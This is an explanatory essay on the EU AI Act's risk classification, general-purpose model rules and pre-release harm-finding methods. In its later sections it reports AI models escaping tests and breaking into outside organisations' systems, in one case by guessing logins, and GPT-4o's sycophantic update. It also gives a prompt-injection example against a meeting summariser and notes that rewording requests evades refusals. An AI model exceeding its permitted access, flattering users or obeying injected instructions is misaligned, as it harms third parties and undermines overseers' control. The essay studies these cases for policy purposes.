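The setting can change what kind of product a system resembles. Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested this in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025). Under US guidance, software that supports a clinician's decision can escape regulation as a medical device if, among other things, the clinician can review the reasons for its advice and isn't relying on it in an emergency. The researchers gave two language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, clinical scenarios and instructions to stay within those limits. The models largely complied in preventive care scenarios, but in emergencies they readily gave the kind of specific direction that would make a product a medical device.

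Neither company sold its model as a medical device. The study shows that a user can put a product to a regulated use by asking it a different question, with no change to the software or its stated purpose. It examined answers rather than patients, so it doesn't show that anyone came to harm, and both models are now old.

### The criticism of closed lists

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, thinks that such mismatches are built into the AI Act. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a closed list of high-risk uses regulates some systems too strictly and misses others. (CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported the paper, though Ebers states that the views are his own.)

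His examples of excessive regulation include tools that find duplicates in a dataset or polish the wording of a text. Annex III can cover these tools if people use them in a listed area, even though they are unlikely to hurt anyone. The exemptions described in the previous section should release most of them, so their makers would mainly have to document and register the exemption. That is a real burden for a small firm, but much lighter than the full high-risk duties.

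Ebers makes a stronger case about the systems the list misses. Health software can affect patients and still fall outside the high-risk tier because it doesn't qualify as a medical device. The summariser's maker could openly advertise it for clinical notes and might still have no high-risk duties, since Annex III has no general entry for health care. The gap would come from the list itself, because the provider would have stated the purpose accurately.

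Some of his other examples are weaker. He points out that the Act leaves out military AI and that most of its rules don't apply to self-driving cars. But the EU regulates vehicles under separate safety laws, and defence is largely a matter for national governments. A legislator who judged every system individually might well have made the same exclusions.

He also objects that the Commission had little evidence of harm when it drew up the list and never explained how its criteria led to these particular entries. He concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary. This goes too far for at least one entry, public benefits, because Lighthouse Reports found evidence of discrimination when it investigated welfare fraud algorithms in five European countries. Still, the Commission may not have weighed such evidence, and the other entries may not have similar support.

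The most serious problem he identifies is that the Act requires a risk management system only for systems that are already high-risk, so providers of other systems have no such duty to look for harms that might justify moving those systems into that tier. The summariser's maker can remain unaware of the clinics without breaking this rule.

### Classifying scenarios instead of systems

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused judgements. Legislators judge abstract risk when they decide that a type of use, such as ranking job applicants, is dangerous enough to regulate. Providers and deployers judge concrete risk when they assess a particular system in its actual use. The Act combines the two. Annex III lists the types of use that are high-risk by default, and a provider can then claim an exemption for its own system.

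Some critics would give concrete risk a much larger role. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, propose applying the tiers to risk scenarios, so that one system could be prohibited in one scenario, high-risk in another and minimal-risk in a third. They borrow their method from research on climate risk, which separates four determinants. Applied to the summariser in a dental practice, they would look like this:

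- **Hazard:** the program leaves out a sentence, perhaps because of a noisy recording.
- **Exposure:** patients' health and privacy are within reach of the mistake.
- **Vulnerability:** some patients have allergies, and some can't read the summary well enough to correct it.
- **Response:** the pharmacist checks prescriptions, and privacy law restricts what the practice may record.

The assessor then considers how these factors interact. Two factors may add to the total risk, or they may make each other worse, as when a model trained on too narrow a range of voices is used with a patient who has an unfamiliar accent. One problem may also cause others. For example, if nobody can tell how a model reached its output, staff may also find the model harder to predict or control. A list that classifies systems only by their intended use can't account for these interactions.

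The proposal also includes a proportionality test, in which the assessor weighs the values that the system threatens or serves against the burden that a tier's duties would place on those same values. The published version, *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024), suggests three uses for the method: changing how the Act sorts systems, letting deployers dispute a high-risk label, and managing risk inside an organisation. Novelli and colleagues considered the last two more feasible at that stage of the legislation.

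### Who makes the estimate

Lists have practical advantages over scenarios. A company can read Annex III before it writes any code, and competitors with the same kind of product start from the same rule. An authority can check most entries without estimating a probability. Judging each scenario would require an estimate for every important combination of users, data, decisions and checks, and a revised estimate whenever one of these changed. This would be especially expensive for small firms.

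A more serious drawback is that the estimate would usually come from the company that benefits from a low one. Gasiola and colleagues call this danger "risk hacking", meaning the choice of whichever interpretation of risk leads to the lightest duties. A provider can do this without falsifying any data.

Suppose the summariser's maker tests it on 500 clinical notes and sees no harm. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of this size has about a 61% chance of finding none. The maker could then estimate both the probability of harm and the expected harm as zero. A cautious assessor might instead use the highest rate reasonably compatible with the test, about 6 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Over 20,000 clinical uses, that gives an expected harm of about 6,000, compared with the true figure of 1,000 in this example. Both have used the 500 notes correctly, but their estimates could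 put the program in different tiers. The maker also has a reason to run fewer tests, since a smaller sample is less likely to reveal any harm.

Whoever estimates the risk can also choose whether to report it per use or across many uses. A 0.1% chance of harm in one clinical use sounds small, but over 20,000 uses it means about 20 expected harms and an almost 100% chance of at least one. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. That would make selective reporting harder, though an authority would still have to decide which estimate determined the tier.

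Gasiola and colleagues interpret the Act as putting severity first, with probability mattering mainly afterward, in decisions about exceptions. This order keeps a very severe harm from being treated as minor just because it is unlikely. It helps explain why a closed list can be reasonable even without good data on how often each use goes wrong.

One project already suggests how companies might use a more flexible system. *AI4People's The AI Act Mitigation Initiative*, inspired by the work of Novelli and colleagues, offers deployers a chance to reassess their systems' risk levels, which it says "could lead to reduced regulatory burdens". Some of those reductions may be justified, but a company would have much less reason to pay for a reassessment that might increase its duties.

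Providers can manipulate lists too, by disclaiming a listed use in the manual. But an authority can compare the manual with the company's advertising, which is easier than checking whether a probability estimate is too generous.

### How each approach handles the cases

Smart Check is a good argument for the list in Annex III. The list covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits, so a similar project would probably be classified as high-risk from the start, and it couldn't use the exemptions because it profiles applicants. A scenario-based assessment might have gone wrong after the city corrected the model. Officials had consulted citizens, tested for bias and reduced it, so they could have argued in good faith for a lower tier shortly before the pilot results showed they were wrong.

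The sepsis model's record offers evidence for both sides. Its accuracy varied so much between hospitals that a single estimate would have misled many of them, as Novelli and colleagues would expect. But an assessment that relied on Epic's figures would have been too optimistic about Michigan. Hospitals could make their own estimates, though Wong and colleagues note that many adopt such tools without testing them locally. The researchers recommend local testing and better ways of handling false alarms. A law could require both without assigning each hospital its own tier.

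The list works badly for the summariser and the chatbots because their dangerous uses are outside the purposes their providers declared. A scenario-based assessment would do better only if somebody thought to include those uses. The knowledge needed to assess them is also divided. For the summariser, the maker can measure how often it makes mistakes, but the clinic knows what decisions follow and who checks them. Neither can work out the probability of harm alone, and the maker, which normally chooses the tier, may not know that the clinic exists.

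These cases are a reason to keep the list as a minimum and use concrete assessments to add duties in particular settings. The basic protections would then still apply if an assessment was too optimistic. The Act's exemptions instead let providers use their own assessments to take listed systems out of the high-risk tier, and the Act doesn't require providers of unlisted systems to assess whether they belong in it.

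## General-purpose models, which have no single intended use

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks and go into many different products, so it has no single intended use to base its risk tier on. The same language model can write a birthday poem, mark an exam, rank job applicants or give advice about a rash. Its maker usually doesn't know which of these a customer plans to use it for.

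The Act's tiers apply to systems, and a model is only the main component of a system. A system also needs an interface, and often access to files and permission to act. Two simple ways of assigning a tier to the model itself both fail. If the model took the strictest tier of any possible use, it would carry the full high-risk duties because someone could use it in hiring, even if people mostly used it to write poems. If it took the tier of its stated purpose, its maker could avoid those duties by not stating a purpose.

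### A law rewritten while still in draft

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes how the text changed. The proposal regulated uses of AI, not the underlying models. In a consultation in August 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and others warned that the draft did not provide for models that span its categories.

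In November 2021, Slovenia suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own rules. It then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. France developed the idea in 2022, and by the end of that year the governments had agreed on some duties for providers of general-purpose systems. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed tiered rules for the underlying models. Negotiators reconciled the two positions that December.

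Uuk offers this history as a reply to critics who say that ChatGPT took the legislators by surprise. He works for the Future of Life Institute and helped shape these provisions, so he isn't neutral, but the dates support him, since outsiders pointed out the gap 15 months before ChatGPT appeared. However, by his own account ChatGPT made the problem politically impossible to ignore, so the outsiders' correct warning had not been enough to settle the matter. The EU was also lucky that the law was still in draft when ChatGPT came out.

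### Separate duties for models

The final Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's research service puts it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give developers who build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models have only the last two duties.

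Providers of models with "systemic risk", whether open or closed, have all these duties and must also evaluate the model, test it by simulating attacks and misuse, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission's examples of systemic risks included chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Fortune (2026).

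A model's class doesn't determine the tier of a system built on it. A recipe app that runs on one of the most powerful models is still a minimal-risk system, and a CV-ranking program that runs on a small open model is still high-risk. This makes sense for the recipe app, because the model's maker has to deal with the dangers that come from the model's power. But the Commission's examples of those dangers are large-scale disasters, which don't resemble a chatbot giving a recruiter biased rankings, so job applicants' protection still depends mostly on the system's tier.

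### What 10^25 operations measure

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers often estimate this number for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion, which is above it.

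The threshold's great advantage is that a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models. But the number measures an input to training, and there are several reasons why it can be a poor guide to danger:

- **Efficiency.** If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model could match an older one at the threshold with only 1.25 × 10^24 operations.
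- **Computation during use.** Many models do better on hard problems when they can work on them for longer, and none of that work counts as training.
- **Tools and permissions.** A model that can run programs and use the internet can do damage that the same model can't do in a plain chat window.
- **Users and safeguards.** The figure is the same for a model with ten users as for one with a billion, and for a model that refuses dangerous requests as for one that doesn't.

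The Act allows for some of this. According to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Commission can change the threshold and can also place a model in the class on other grounds, such as its test results, its range of inputs and outputs, or its reach in the EU market. A provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The threshold therefore works as a first filter, but it can't help with the sort of harm discussed in the previous section because it doesn't reflect what people will use the model for.

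### Who becomes the provider

Teichmann notes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that such adaptable models raise difficult questions about who is accountable. In an easy case, a company buys access to a language model, builds a CV-ranking product around it and sells the product under its own name. The company has developed a new system and is the provider under the ordinary definition.

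Article 25 is for firms that take over a system somebody else has already put on the market. They acquire a provider's duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, if they substantially modify one and it remains high-risk, or if they change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The European Commission confirms that the last of these includes general-purpose systems. This is how the rules would probably apply to some firms that want to rank job applicants:

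| What the firm does | Its role |
| --- | --- |
| Uses a finished CV-ranking system as instructed | Deployer |
| Sells that system under its own brand | Provider, though a contract may allocate the duties differently |
| Retrains that system in a way its maker didn't plan for, which affects compliance | Provider |
| Sets up a general-purpose chatbot to score every application it receives | Provider, if the chatbot was not already high-risk |
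| Pastes 40 CVs into the chatbot one afternoon and asks for the best five | Unclear |

The last case can be read as leaving the chatbot's purpose as its maker's documents specify, or as giving it a new purpose because the recruiter used it for hiring. If she counts as a provider, a café owner who uses a chatbot to help hire a waiter may also have to write technical documentation for a language model. If she doesn't, the 40 applicants may miss out on the protection they would have had if she had bought a specialised tool.

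A sensible boundary would separate a lasting set-up from an occasional question, since a firm that connects a chatbot to its applications inbox has clearly given it a specific use. But this would still leave the 40 applicants unprotected. The Commission's forthcoming guidelines on Article 25 may settle the matter.

A firm rarely becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by modifying one. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating the firm as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations. Few customers will come near that threshold, but much less retraining can remove a model's safeguards.

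### When a broad product counts as high-risk

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems are meant to stop makers of general-purpose products from avoiding the high-risk tier by leaving the products' purpose vague. Paragraph 10 distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, as the Act does. Paragraph 12 covers products that can do almost anything.

Under paragraph 12, an authority would look at everything the provider has written about the system, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documents. If these present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, "in particular" where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material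 promotes those uses. Any limits should be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

This seems to bring foreseeable use into the definition of intended use. To see how far it goes, consider three products whose makers all know that some recruiters will use them to compare applicants:

1. The meeting summariser, which its maker advertises only for office meetings.
2. A chatbot that its maker advertises for "any task at work", with no exclusions.
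3. The same chatbot from another company, which rules out decisions about job applicants in all its material.

Only the second becomes high-risk under paragraph 12, although the use is equally foreseeable for all three. Foreseeability therefore isn't sufficient, and the tier still depends on what the provider says. Paragraph 12 mainly changes how a product is classified when its documents don't mention a use such as hiring. That use counts as part of the product's purpose if the product is broad, but not if it is narrow.

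For the second chatbot, though, the two concepts merge. Ranking applicants would otherwise be a foreseeable use outside the chatbot's purpose, but paragraph 12 makes it an intended use. The paragraph would do the same for every other high-risk use that the chatbot's maker could foresee and didn't exclude.

It is doubtful that the Act's wording allows this. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use *specified* by the provider, including its specific context and conditions, and "any task at work" specifies very little. The Commission could reply that a company that invites every use cannot fairly object when an authority treats every use as intended. That reply is reasonable if the uses count as intended because the company invited them, not because they were foreseeable. The reference to foreseeable uses makes the paragraph harder to defend, because the Act has a separate term for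 them.

Article 25 also fits poorly with a very broad reading of paragraph 12, because it refers to general-purpose systems that are not classified as high-risk. The legislators evidently expected such systems to exist. They can still exist under paragraph 12, but mainly where a provider has taken care to exclude the uses in Annex III.

### What this would mean for an ordinary chatbot

Suppose the maker of the second chatbot did nothing before the high-risk rules start in December 2027. People can use a chatbot to rank applicants, mark exams, assess a borrower's creditworthiness or evaluate an asylum claim, all uses listed in Annex III. The maker would need to manage the risks of each use, state how accurate the chatbot is at it and design suitable human oversight. An accuracy figure for marking school essays doesn't show how well the chatbot evaluates asylum claims, so the maker would be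 doing the work of a dozen specialised companies for uses it may not want.

Hardly any company would choose this, and most will probably copy the third chatbot and exclude the high-risk uses. Their advertising would have to match their legal terms, because a single advertisement in which a manager asks the chatbot to choose between two job candidates could undo the exclusion.

The draft doesn't make clear whether the chatbot must also refuse such requests. The law firm William Fry, in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, warns providers that contractual exclusions "without coherent operational substance" will not protect them. This goes a little further than the draft, which covers only how providers describe the limits. It would be the better rule, because an exclusion in a contract doesn't protect applicants if the chatbot still ranks them whenever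 somebody asks. But a recruiter can get around a refusal by removing the word "applicant" and asking which of five people has the strongest record in sales.

If the exclusion succeeds, the maker stays out of the high-risk tier. A recruiter who ignores it may end up like the HR department that repurposed the summariser, with a provider's duties but no right to the maker's documentation. The expected harm to applicants does not change unless the exclusion persuades recruiters to follow it.

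### Harm before any release

All these rules assume that somebody releases a product and somebody else uses it. But in 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests.

OpenAI reported in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic said its model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A legal commentary in Chinese, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), lists Meta's Muse Spark among the models that reached outside systems during evaluations. In September, Google reported that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing login details that it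 treated as within the test's scope (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

The affected organisations were not customers, and no deployer had chosen to use the models on them. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face case was a research model available only inside the company. A tier that takes effect when a product goes on the market could not have prevented this. The tests may well have been useful, since developers need to know what a model can do before they release it, but they exposed outsiders to a risk that the developers had meant to contain.

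### Whether the research exemption covers an escape

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He added that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a model that escapes a test has gone into service (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

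A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited the Hugging Face incident, which did affect customers in the EU. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having a rule about escapes, but weaker support for reading the Act this way, because a model goes "on the market" when a provider supplies it, and a model that breaks into a company has not been supplied to it.

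*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. A developer that meant to keep its model in a closed environment was not running that kind of trial, even if the test led to an attack on a real company. Whether the exemption applies can therefore depend on what the provider intended.

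The Commission also told Soares that the duties on the most advanced models apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This works well for a model that eventually reaches the market, because its provider can't ignore what happened during development. But a recital of the Act says that the duties apply once a model is on the market, so the Commission's argument works less well for an internal research model that may never be released.

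Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, offers the Commission a more promising argument. Under the same recital, a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Developers often let their staff use new models for real work, such as writing code, months before the public can. Pistillo argues that this can count as putting a system into service, in which case the Act would cover the model even if the company never sold it. The recital exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

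A separate exemption covers models developed and used only for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction and defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions. A test that ends inside another company's network would be unlikely to meet that standard, though a court would not have to apply the chemicals law definition.

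Much would therefore depend on facts that outsiders don't have, especially whether staff also used the models for ordinary work. If they did, the Commission has a reasonable case. If a model existed only for testing, Scannell's reading fits the text better. Even then, the Commission might be able to act against the company over its released models by showing that the company's methods for assessing and containing risk were inadequate. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents.

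### The Commission's response so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That month it sent its first requests for information to several leading developers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a spokesperson said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Those powers would do little about a model that was never on sale.

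The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to its page on the panel. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

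Both companies have since answered two rounds of questions. The second round covered how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). The Commission has refused to publish the number of incidents.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the research exemption. The Commission confirmed only that it was still assessing the companies' replies, and it has not found that either broke the law.

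## How developers and regulators search for harms before release

The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are partly about whether the companies looked hard enough for risks before their models got into other people's systems. Developers and regulators have several ways of looking, each meant to produce a list of possible harms. Estimating how often those harms would happen is a separate problem.

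### The steps in the Code of Practice

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models sets out how providers of the most powerful models should search for risks. Independent experts drafted the chapter, and the European Commission published it in 2025. A provider first compiles a list of risks, drawing on broad categories such as risks to public health and fundamental rights, on past incidents and near misses, and on information from the Commission's AI Office. It then considers the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones its model could pose. Every provider's list includes the four systemic risks named in the previous section, from chemical, biological and nuclear incidents to harmful manipulation, regardless of the model.

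For each risk on the list, the provider writes scenarios in which it happens. The provider then tests the model, gathers evidence from outside sources such as incident databases or interviews, and works out how the model could lead to the harm. Next, it estimates probability and severity, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin. A provider must also decide who in the company oversees risk, owns it, monitors it and provides assurance, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

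The procedure requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in "appropriate" detail, and largely leaves the provider to decide what that means. Signatories were still discussing in 2026 how to write realistic scenarios of manipulation, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. The EU's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for these risks as still in development. Providers don't have to complete the full procedure until just before a model goes on the market, and run lighter tests during development, so a model could escape from an early test before its provider has finished looking for risks.

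The Code also covers only risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact on the EU market, so the case of one dentist with a faulty summary is far outside its scope.

Regulators do less searching of their own. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting warned that AI Office staff constantly had urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to watch the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the Office. They recommended a special foresight unit.

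### Starting from an attacker

Threat modelling starts with a person who wants to do harm. The modeller asks who that person is, what they would gain, what steps they would take and how the AI system would help. The result is a chain of events, and the developer can test or block each link. (The Code calls this "risk modelling", because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.)

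A supplier in a price negotiation could benefit from a false record of the meeting. While people are packing up, he might say aloud that the summary should show agreement on a 10% increase. If the meeting summariser treats his words as an instruction, everyone will receive a false summary. The maker can test for this by playing such sentences to the program.

The method works best when the attacker is described precisely. For model theft, the European Commission's Code describes one type of outside attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Engineers can design a defence against that attacker. A richer group might get through it, but the company knows which attackers it has and hasn't prepared for.

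However, the dentist isn't an attacker and gains nothing from a note that leaves out an allergy, so a threat model that starts from motives won't cover her case.

In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. They need access, time and some idea of what to try, and they produce a record of failures. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but a week without one proves much less because someone else might have tried a different trick. The Code therefore requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It also requires most providers to give independent evaluators free access to released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version gives an idea of what a user could do after getting round the other safeguards.

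Outsiders usually can't judge how good a company's red-teaming is. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) cites a review that found non-disclosure agreements generally hide the practice, and notes that some researchers call red-teaming "security theatre". The Code helps a little, because a provider normally can't delay an independent evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days.

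### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps someone do something dangerous. Researchers assign volunteers at random to attempt a task with or without the model, often a harmless stand-in for the real thing, and compare the results:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 200 people with no scientific training try a safe laboratory procedure that resembles one step in making a pathogen. All of them can use the internet, and half can also use an AI model. Of the 100 with the model, 16 succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 without it. The uplift is 6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 15 points. The trial is compatible with a model that doesn't help at all and with one that more than doubles the success rate.

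A bigger trial would narrow that range, but evaluators would still have to decide what the control group can use. If it can use last year's models, a new model may add only 3 points. Its provider can honestly report a small uplift, and so can the next provider. After ten such releases, people would be 30 points better at the task than with no model.

Volunteers also don't have an attacker's motivation or months to spend. And researchers can run an uplift trial only for a harm that somebody has already thought of.

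### Releasing to a few people first

In a staged release, the provider gives a system to a small group, watches what happens and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The Code suggests limiting access to vetted users at first, or waiting before letting people download the model's parameters. Amsterdam's trial of its welfare algorithm on live applications was a kind of staged release, and it showed that the corrected model was still biased.

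This method's advantage over the others is that it can reveal uses nobody imagined. If the summariser's maker had started with 50 customers and asked them every month what they were recording, it might have learned about the dentist.

The harms a staged release reveals depend on who is in the trial group and what the provider measures. Vetted security researchers won't use a chatbot the way a lonely teenager does. Recruiters testing a CV-screening program may like the time it saves, but the applicants it wrongly rejects aren't in the trial to report the problem. Some harms also take longer to appear than any trial lasts. If a model will be available to download, the provider has to stage access before then, because it can't get the copies back.

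### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI ran several kinds of test before it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. It still had to withdraw the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

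The problem began in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tried it alone, but OpenAI believes the combination weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

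Before launch, the update went through these checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
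| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged such behaviour. Some of its researchers were working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. People at OpenAI had foreseen the harm, but nobody had turned their concern into a test that could stop a launch.

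The A/B test was also close to useless for this purpose. People tend to like being flattered, so training on thumbs-up ratings had helped make the model more flattering, and the developer then used the same kind of rating as evidence that the update was good. Testing on a hundred times as many users would probably have led to the same wrong conclusion, with greater statistical confidence.

OpenAI's expert testers weren't specifically checking for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because its numbers were good and the testers' concerns were vague. It now calls this "the wrong call". That seems right in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Without that figure, it's hard to know how many good updates a company would block if it stopped every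 launch that made a tester uneasy.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problems with the model's behaviour were clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an early explanation quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy, to consider a trial phase for volunteers, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

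OpenAI also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Too much praise for someone's computer code is a nuisance, but too much praise for their plan to stop taking medication could be dangerous. Most of the safety tests looked for malicious users, and this case didn't involve any.

The Code, which came out a few months later, includes public mental health among the risks providers should consider when compiling their lists. That might have helped, but flattery may not count as a systemic risk under the Code, because a model doesn't need to be advanced to flatter someone.

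### Impact assessments

An impact assessment starts from the people a system could affect. The assessor describes the system and its setting, answers a set of questions, and records who could be harmed, how, and what the organisation will do about it.

Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm those groups could suffer. They must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, and then notify the authority of the results. It makes sense to give deployers this duty because they know the context.

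But few deployers have to do this assessment. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city with a system like Amsterdam's would have to do one, but an ordinary private employer with a CV-ranking program would not. Neither would the dentist, because the summariser isn't a high-risk system.

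The assessor may also find the right harm but not know how far to reduce it. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, points out that there is no numerical threshold for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, so somebody has to decide how much bias is acceptable.

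Studies of impact assessment forms are fairly encouraging about their potential but less encouraging about how people use them. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), classroom teams each filled in one of three existing forms for one of two imaginary products, either a general video chatbot or a version that interviewed job applicants. The study concluded that such forms can help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them. Because the products didn't exist, the study couldn't compare the teams' predictions with actual harms.

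In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how one technology organisation used such forms. ("RAI" is short for responsible AI.) Its governance team had put a lot of work into templates and training. Even so, one data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and one team filled in its forms afterward, just so it could show clients that it had complied. The study covered only one organisation, but others may well be similar.

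### Software that lists harms

Researchers have built tools to help people think of harms. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes one of the early ones, AHA!, which uses a language model to write examples of how a planned system could hurt different groups. *BLIP* (2024) gathers and summarises undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. Computer scientists who used it considered more, and more varied, consequences than they did from their own knowledge or a web search.

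*ExploreGen* (2024) starts one step earlier, using a language model to list possible uses of a technology and then sort each one into a tier under the AI Act, with reasons. This is promising for a law based on intended use because the list can include uses the provider didn't intend. It might have alerted the summariser's maker to its use for clinical notes before any dentist tried it.

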